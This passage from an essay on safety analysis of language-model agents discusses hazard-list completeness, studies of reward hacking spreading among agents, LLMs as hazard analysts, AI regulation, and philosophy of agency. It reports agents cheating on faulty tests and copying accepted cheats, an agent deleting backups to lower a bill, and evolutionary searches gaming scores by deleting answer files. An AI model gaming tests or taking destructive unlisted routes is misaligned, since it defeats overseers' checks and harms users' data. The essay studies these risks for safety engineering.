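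Software testers know this problem from greybox fuzzers, programs that generate test inputs, keep those that reach new code, and vary them to reach more. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, show that a fuzzer's chance of finding a particular error rises as it collects such inputs. Estimators designed for purely random testing then greatly underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. Böhme and colleagues developed estimators that correct for this, but a fuzzer's search is much simpler than an agent's.

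Replacing the model causes a more abrupt change. *NOVA* (2026) points out that the estimate applies only to whatever is currently generating the samples. A new model may make different mistakes, so counts from the old one are a poor guide. According to the same paper, the estimate's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so a company needs about four times as many incidents to halve it. A company that changes models every few months may never record enough incidents from any of them.

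Agents can also change one another's behaviour while the model stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to tailor the program to the test and to report a problem they couldn't solve. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

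In another experiment, Vaid put one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, the share of agents cheating had risen from 11% to 30%. Across these networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

An analyst who tested these agents one at a time would have listed cheating as a fairly rare hazard. Copying also distorts the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose the company with 200 incidents has 200 more, all because one agent found a new shortcut and 199 others copied it. The number of kinds seen once is still 30, so the estimate falls to 30 ÷ 400, or 7.5%, and the list looks more complete even though an agent has just found a gap in it. Counting the 200 new incidents as one would avoid this, but the company can do so only if it knows that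 the agents copied one another.

Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172, and the record marked nearly all of them as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat there cheated too. A hazard list that agents can read might spread methods in the same way, especially if it includes the code. An honest agent's warning to the team about the faulty test helped if it came early. After the warning, 20% cheated if the record hadn't yet marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated if it had.

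The cheating did not spread to every model or every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how a cheat spreads than of how often one arises. Still, a company can't assume that incidents among its agents are independent.

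### Language models as hazard analysts

If agents find new means quickly, people may need help to extend the list just as quickly. Language models can write long lists. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to apply a modified form of STPA to a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They started from 20 groups of people with an interest in the app and identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

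Hong and colleagues found some of the hazards useful and unexpected, such as the app recommending trails in dangerous conditions. But the list also needed a lot of shortening, and the model, with human supervision, merged the 1,159 hazards into 50. One of the 50 is the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring the system's performance, which is a missing safeguard rather than a hazard in Leveson and Thomas's sense. An engineer who spent five minutes on each of the original hazards would need nearly 100 hours to check them all. Hong and colleagues found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and they warn developers not to rely on the model's judgement.

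*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) presents a tool that divides the work differently. An ordinary program creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. A language model then fills in each entry or explains why it doesn't apply. The model can't skip an entry, but it also supplies the controllers and commands, and the program can't detect any that are missing.

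They tried five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The number of unsafe control actions listed per system ranged from 45 with the tersest model to 183 with the most thorough. They also had the tool analyse itself and checked the results for 29 safety principles. Of these, 21 were about how to write a good analysis and 8 were about overseeing the tool, such as keeping a log of every request to the model.

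| Models used together | Principles about the analysis | Principles about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

The stronger models did much better, but the test was easier because their instructions included all 29 principles. They weren't simply repeating the principles, since the eight on oversight hardly ever appeared in analyses of hardware. Still, Tetteh and colleagues detected the principles by searching for key phrases, which longer texts are more likely to contain. When they gave the weaker pair a wordier description of the same tool, the pair's oversight score rose from 3 to 8.

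Neither study compared the models with experienced analysts. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, cite two earlier evaluations in which at most about half of a model's STPA results were correct. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, the case study with ChatGPT, concluded that the model was inadequate without human help but might outperform experts if people designed the process carefully. All of these used older models, and today's would probably do better. But checking whether a model's suggestions are correct doesn't show which hazards it missed. To find those, researchers would need to compare its list with later incidents, as the FAA's evaluation did for STPA.

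### Would the analyst miss what the agent misses?

A language model that looks for an agent's hazards may have the same weaknesses as the agent. Two analysts who each miss 30% of hazards will together miss only 9% if their omissions are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same ones.

Similarity can help an analyst predict the agent's means. A copy of the cloud-bill agent, asked for a hundred ways to lower the bill, will probably think of many that the agent would try. It may be worse at noticing which of them are dangerous. If the agent deletes the backups because it doesn't realise that they are the only other copy, an analyst with the same training could easily make the same mistake. The analyst also lacks some of the information that the agent finds while working, such as the stray key at PocketOS.

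One reply is to use several models from different companies. Tetteh and colleagues' tool can do this and show engineers where the models disagree, but their results suggest that the gain may be small. When four models from three companies analysed the tool, they covered 9, 12, 15 and 17 of the 21 principles about analysis. Together they covered 17, so the three weaker models covered none that the best one had missed. The models also agreed more than their wording suggested. Comparing entries by meaning instead of by shared words raised measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points on most kinds of entry.

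Another reply is to keep people involved. Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that a model can counteract engineers' confirmation bias, their tendency to notice what supports their existing view of the system. In their process, an engineer rejects the model's bad suggestions and adds hazards that it missed. This is more promising, because a person and a model probably have less in common than two models do. But none of these studies measured how much a person's blind spots overlap with a model's.

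### Finished and growing lists in the law

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, so they have no systematic list to extend. Most standards for managing AI risk were also written for systems with a narrow purpose, though some newer rules go further.

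Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify other risks, drawing on incidents, near misses and monitoring after release, so the list is expected to grow beyond these four. The code also calls for open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, similar to carmakers' search for unknown scenarios.

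The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, comes closer to assuming a finished list. It covers physical machines, including those with "self-evolving" behaviour, which change as they learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that may arise later in the machine's life, but only those that, when the machine goes on the market, are foreseeable as part of its intended evolution. The regulation addresses other hazards partly by requiring the control system to keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space. These limits are practical for a robot arm, but an office agent has no movement space, and an instruction such as "lower the cloud bill" hardly defines what it may do.

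California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. From 2027, California will publish anonymised yearly summaries of the reports it receives, which other developers could use to extend their own lists.

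These laws assume that developers will keep learning, but California's SB 53 defines four kinds of reportable incident in advance. Three involve actual harm: injury or death after unauthorised access to a model, injury or death after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The PocketOS deletion would not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive anyone to escape its controls.

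A high reporting threshold spares developers and officials many trivial reports, but it leaves out most of the small incidents from which people could learn about new routes to disaster before one happens. If California received five reports in a year, all of different kinds, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next report would be of a new kind is 5 ÷ 5, or 100%.

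## Is this practical difference what makes the break question matter?

Carmakers and lawmakers have to decide whether to treat a hazard list as finished or expect it to keep growing. For language-model agents, that decision is tied to the break question of whether they differ in kind from earlier algorithmic systems or only in degree. Philosophers and computer scientists have given several answers, mostly without considering hazard lists.

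### Agency by degrees

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more it shows their four characteristics, so a search engine and a language-model agent are on the same scale. They chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They also distinguish agency from bugs, since a system can do something unforeseen without any mistake in its code.

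The idea of a scale is older than language models. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), Wooldridge and Jennings introduced it to AI in 1995. Their weak notion of agency required autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses and initiative, and their stronger notion added human-like properties such as belief and intention. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, finds that many writers rely on a definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. Under that definition, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent it depends on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. Hazard lists also consist of what designers know, so they are likely to cover a system less well when it depends less on that knowledge.

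In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate four systems on four scales, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far the system acts without outside control. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, and changes to the physical world count for more than changes to a simulation. The other two scales are the complexity of its goals and its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do.

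| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Both language models are old, and today's agents would score higher. Even so, the ratings show why a total score for agency would mislead a hazard analyst. The car matches or beats Claude on every scale except generality, but its means are easier to list. Endless unexpected situations can arise on the road, but the car can do little in response except steer, speed up, brake and signal. An analyst should pay most attention to generality and to the tools a system has.

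Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that generality also comes in degrees. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) likewise describes autonomy as continuous, and as depending partly on where people use the system. But a system can suddenly move far along these scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that giving the same model tools, memory or better reasoning can bring "phase shifts" in what it can do.

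### Predicting a system from its goal

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. With the physical stance, people work from its material and the laws of physics. With the design stance, they assume it will do what it was designed to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. With the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly.

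An FMEA team uses the design stance to state what each part is for and the physical stance to work out how it could fail. Neither stance helps much in predicting how an office agent will lower a cloud bill, so people naturally turn to the intentional stance.

The intentional stance works on people, most mammals and chess computers, and even a little on thermostats. Dennett considers the objection that it works on anything. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is because it "wants" to, but this tells us nothing we didn't already know. In his view, people are free to take the stance or not, but how well it predicts a system's behaviour is an objective fact.

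The stance predicts results better than it predicts means. In Dennett's example, an observer may be sure that a stock trader won't buy shares in utilities today, but can't predict the exact trades. Similarly, a manager can predict that the office agent will lower the bill, but not that it will do so by having an account closed. Dennett counts this neutrality about details as a strength, because the prediction holds whichever details turn out to be true, but it is a weakness for somebody who has to list the possible means. The weakness matters less in chess, where the rules fix the legal moves and perhaps half a dozen of them are worth considering.

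Dennett also imagines improving a thermostat step by step. At first it can only register that a room is too hot or too cold and switch the boiler. He gives it an eye that notices shivering people, and some knowledge of geography, so that it can conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. Eventually it chooses the boiler's fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. It doesn't suddenly become a believer at any step, though its states become more and more definitely about heat and this particular room. The safety analyst's job changes a great deal, because the first thermostat has only two actions, while the last one deals with suppliers and spends money, much like the office agent.

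The forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the design stance is enough to explain ordinary programs, but that the intentional stance explains language models better, partly because people hold human-like conversations with them. This would be a break in how people explain software, but not the one that matters to a hazard analyst, because a chatbot with no tools can hold such conversations too.

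### Two formal tests

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. An observer starts with even odds and compares how well the two types of description predict what the system did:

P(agent) = G ÷ (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the agent descriptions, and D is the same probability averaged over the device descriptions.

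They test this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons, any of which an agent might be heading for. A device chooses each move based on its previous move and what is in the square ahead, which allows 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, different rules. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps across empty squares, straight towards the red balloon and no other. In the simpler version of the formulas, the goal of reaching the red balloon gives this path a probability of 1/11. With four equally likely goals, G is 1/44. D is 1/286, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 87%. But an observer who allowed for 400 possible goals, only one of which fitted the path, would get 6% from the same ten steps.

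The answer therefore depends on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues intend. They regard a thermostat as borderline because the device description, "start heating if it is too cold", and the agent description, "keep the room near this temperature", are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, the part that proposes moves, is much simpler to describe as an agent that wants to win at Go than as a device, which would take a huge list of numbers.

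Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. By that standard, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might count as an agent that wants to stop the water. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

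The main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and another to its right. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and by going left, 30%. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, the mouse will start to go left. This change is the evidence that it was going right to get the cheese.

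A thermostat is not an agent by this test. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. The thermostat together with its designers does count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by trial and error, because the finished program generally doesn't adapt as the training process does. AlphaGo's policy network would presumably fail the test for this reason, although it looks like an agent to Orseau and colleagues.

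A language-model agent also runs on a model whose training has finished, but it can read. If the supplier began to charge for deleting files, the agent could find this in the price list and change its plan the same day. A short script that reads the price list and picks the cheapest type of storage also adapts to new prices, and an analyst could list everything the script might do. Adapting to new prices therefore isn't enough to show a break between language-model agents and earlier programs. The test can help show what a system is aiming at, but passing it doesn't mean that the system's means are open-ended. The result also depends on which variables the researchers include, as Kenton and colleagues point out.

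### Does broad knowledge create a break?

Jackson and colleagues come closer to describing a break when they contrast AI systems with reactors and aircraft, whose failure modes engineers can specify. They add that language models have opaque reasoning and can fail in ways that hide their errors, so probabilistic risk assessment suits them poorly without major changes. This claim is about the limits of a method, and it can be true even if agents are not a new kind of thing.

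Even if breadth of knowledge grew smoothly, it could produce such a limit. Suppose a system reaches its goal by taking three actions in order, and an analyst has time to check 10,000 plans.

| Actions the system knows | Possible plans | Share the analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | All |
| 100 | 1 million | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.001% |

As a system's possible actions increase, the analyst goes from checking everything to checking almost nothing, though no single added action makes the difference. The cloud-bill example shows how this happens. One route to data loss uses knowledge of storage, another uses knowledge of suppliers, and the third uses knowledge of what colleagues will do as a favour. AlphaGo, by contrast, encodes a great deal about Go but nothing about the company that runs its computers.

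An analyst can sometimes group a million plans under a few headings, so the number of plans alone doesn't determine whether hazards can be listed in advance. Grouping works if every plan in a group has the same effect on the data, which is easier to establish for moves in a board game than for emails.

### James's squirrel

These answers partly address different questions, though they seem to conflict. William James's lecture *What Pragmatism Means* (1907) describes a way to deal with such disputes. James was camping with friends who were arguing about whether a man had gone round a squirrel. The squirrel clung to a tree, and as the man ran round the tree to see it, it kept moving so that the trunk was always between them.

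James replied that the answer depended on what they practically meant by "going round". If they meant being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man did go round it. If they meant being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he didn't, because its belly faced him the whole time. Some campers called this an evasion, but most thought it had settled the argument.

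James credited the method to the philosopher Charles Peirce. Peirce's maxim in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) is that our idea of a thing consists entirely of our idea of its conceivable practical effects. To call something hard, for example, is to say that many other substances won't scratch it. James turned this into a test by which a dispute is idle if it would make no difference to anyone which side was right.

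Peirce imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. He thought there would be nothing false in calling it soft, since nobody had tested its hardness. A safety engineer can't reason this way about an agent that has never encountered a login problem, because hazard analysis is largely about situations that haven't happened yet. Engineers are better served by Peirce's claim that a habit depends on how it would lead us to act in any possible circumstances, "no matter how improbable they may be".

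Applying the method to the break question means asking what would be different if language-model agents differed in kind from earlier software. For a company about to install an agent, the difference is in what it can rely on. If the agent is like earlier software, the company can list the hazards, deal with each one and have reasonable assurance that little risk remains. If it isn't, the same work doesn't provide that assurance, and the company needs protection that doesn't depend on knowing which route the agent will take. The thesis is that the break question matters because of this difference, and that it can be answered without settling whether the agent has a mind.

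### Six cases

The thesis is easier to judge against particular systems.

| System | What selects its means | Can analysts list the means? | Can a hazard list give assurance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Its designers | Yes, heating on or off | Yes, with the usual gaps |
| Chess engine | A search among legal moves | Yes, every move, though not every strategy | Yes, with the usual gaps |
| Evolutionary search in a simulator | Random changes and a score | Not if the simulator has unknown faults | Not alone, but people can inspect the results before using them |
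| Language model with a fixed menu | The model, among a few buttons | Yes, if no button accepts scripts or free text | Yes, with the usual gaps |
| Language-model agent with general tools | The model | No | Not alone |
| Human employee | The employee | No | Not alone |

Like AlphaGo, the chess engine can invent strategies that surprise experts, but none of its legal moves can delete a file.

The fourth and fifth systems could run on the same model. They differ in their tools, so the practical difference belongs to the whole system. Asking whether language models differ in kind from earlier programs, without saying what the models can do, is like asking whether the man went round the squirrel.

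Evolutionary search is the strongest counterexample to the view that the difference began with language models. A program makes many copies of a design, changes them at random, keeps those that score best and repeats. It needs no language or general knowledge. Yet *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of results that surprised the researchers, many from searches that had exploited a faulty score or simulator.

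In one experiment, the search was supposed to repair faulty programs and scored each one by how closely its output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring program gave every candidate a perfect score when there was nothing to compare. In another experiment, the search had to fix a program that sorted numbers, and it produced one that always returned an empty list. The tests accepted this because nothing in an empty list is out of order.

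Closing one loophole sometimes led to another. The researcher Krcah wanted simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity. Some became tall towers that didn't move. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell over head first and swung their feet into the air. In another project, physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms in the same place. When the physicists corrected their model, the search found a result that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

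This pattern makes agents hard to protect against with a list, and it appeared in 1990s software. But evolutionary search has limits that a language-model agent doesn't share. It finds a loophole by trying huge numbers of candidates, so it needs somewhere to fail repeatedly without much harm and a score that rises soon after a success. The search could delete the answer files because its programs could reach them and the score rose at once, but it would be very unlikely to produce a polite email to a supplier's support desk. A language model can write that email at the first attempt because it was trained on text about what support desks do.

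The researchers usually managed to block the unwanted solutions eventually. Lehman and colleagues report that in the program-repair experiments, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs. We can't tell from their collection how often this happens, because they chose the best stories from 90 submissions. But it suggests that people can complete a list of hazards for an inventive search if its environment is small enough and they can keep repeating the experiment.

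### A graded difference and a yes-or-no decision

A sceptic could say that the last column of the table presents a difference of degree as a sharp division. Hazard lists for ordinary machines are incomplete too, and analysts can't say at what point the gaps become a difference in kind.

The tendency to look for another route when engineers block the first also varies by degree, though it is usually given as the reason agents are different. Suppose an agent would destroy customer data by some listed route in 10% of its jobs, and engineers block every listed route. The remaining risk depends on how often the blocked agent switches to an unlisted route that is just as harmful.

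| Blocked agents that find an unlisted harmful route | Remaining risk per job | Share of the original risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 100% | 10% | None |

The sceptic is right that this table has no break, but the company still has to decide, yes or no, whether to install the agent with only the hazard list to protect its data. If it can accept a 0.2% risk per job, the list is enough for the agent in the second row and far from enough for the one in the third. Driving automation similarly improves gradually, but engineers sort it into six levels, and the driver must be ready to take over at level 3 but not at level 4.

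The thesis then holds in a weaker form. The practical question has a definite answer for a particular agent, task and acceptable level of risk, but not for language-model agents in general. A new model could change the answer for the same task.

### Algorithms on both sides

The six cases also show that whether a system's means can be listed in advance doesn't depend on whether it is an earlier algorithm or a language model. Evolutionary search is an older algorithm, yet its designers couldn't list its means. The means of a language model with four buttons can be listed, as a thermostat's can. The system most like an office agent is a human employee.

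This objection succeeds against the break question as people usually ask it. A better question is whether a system's means are closed or open-ended. Language-model agents still matter to that version because they have brought software with open-ended means into ordinary offices. In 2023, Chan and colleagues explained that research on automated decisions had paid little attention to highly agentic systems because such systems weren't yet in widespread public use. The experiments with evolved programs mostly affected the people running them, who lost some time when a result was strange. An office agent works on live data, and its mistakes reach customers.

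So part of what changed is where people use such software. That has as much to do with companies as with language models, but it gives safety engineers a good reason to ask the question now.

### What the analyst must know about the agent

Another objection is that the practical test relies on the theory it was meant to avoid, because its answers depend on the agent's goals and knowledge. To judge whether a blocked agent will look for another route, an analyst needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve. To judge whether it will avoid deleting the last backup, the analyst needs to know whether it can tell that the backup is the last one.

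They can also affect a safety verdict directly. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommendation software from pushing people towards extreme opinions. The software would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than real clicks. Earlier researchers drew a causal diagram of this design and concluded that the software would have no incentive to influence opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the user model was made. If engineers built it from records of past clicks, it reflects how people's opinions change when they see recommendations. The software then adapts to that influence, and its effect on opinions is no longer just a side effect. The original diagram is the same whether or not the model was built this way, so an analyst who relied on it could approve a dangerous design.

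Asking the agent isn't a reliable shortcut, since *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence. The book also distinguishes a model's behaviour from its internal representations and mechanisms, and finds little evidence so far on how memory and tools affect questions about understanding.

The objection is correct, and a practical test cannot replace theory. But the test narrows the theory engineers need to one about the agent's goals, which they can study by experiment without knowing whether the agent is conscious. Using the idea behind the mouse and the cheese, they could run the office agent 100 times in a simulated company where backups cost money, and 100 times in one where they are free. If it deletes the backups 20 times in the first company and never in the second, it is probably deleting them to save money, and blocking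 one method may lead it to try another. If it deletes them 20 times in both, cost is probably not the reason. It may be misreading a label, which engineers can correct as they would in an ordinary program.

### Responsibility and moral status

According to the thesis, hazard lists are why the break question matters. People also ask it because they want to know whom to blame when an agent causes harm, and whether anyone can wrong the agent itself.

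Blame may depend less on a break than it seems to. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system an agent does not shift moral responsibility away from people. They compare the people behind the system to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They take seriously the criticism that talk of AI agency hides the human decisions behind a system, but conclude that denying that agency would make it harder to notice when people are giving up control.

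*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that computer scientists define agency differently from lawyers and economists. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), an agent in law agrees to act for somebody else and under that person's control, and must act only for that person's benefit. Because software does not agree to anything, a court may see an employee and an office agent as quite different even if a hazard analyst sees them as alike.

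The practical difference still affects blame. If a company knows that nobody can list all the ways its agent might destroy data, being unable to foresee the particular way is a poor excuse. It could have foreseen that there would be some way, and kept a copy the agent couldn't reach.

Moral status is a more serious problem for the thesis. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concentrates on language agents because, among existing AI systems, they have the strongest case for wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. Its main example is a group of agents in a simulated town called Smallville. These agents store their experiences in memory, reflect on them and plan the next day. The paper argues that people already explain minds this way when they talk about beliefs, desires and plans.

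If systems of this kind do have wellbeing, the break question matters even where hazard lists work perfectly. Sorting systems by wellbeing would also put the break in a different place than sorting them by whether their hazards can be listed. Smallville's agents can do little outside their simulation, so they might have wellbeing while posing almost no danger to anyone's data. An evolutionary search can find unlisted means without anyone supposing that it has feelings.

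Whether an agent can suffer would make a difference to the agent and to how people ought to treat it. A defender of the thesis can't dismiss that question as idle metaphysics, because it passes James's own test. He asked for a difference in fact and conduct, "imposed on somebody, somehow, somewhere and somewhen". So safety practice isn't the only reason to care about the break question. But engineers can still answer their own version of it, about which systems a hazard list can make safe, without waiting for philosophers to agree about wellbeing.
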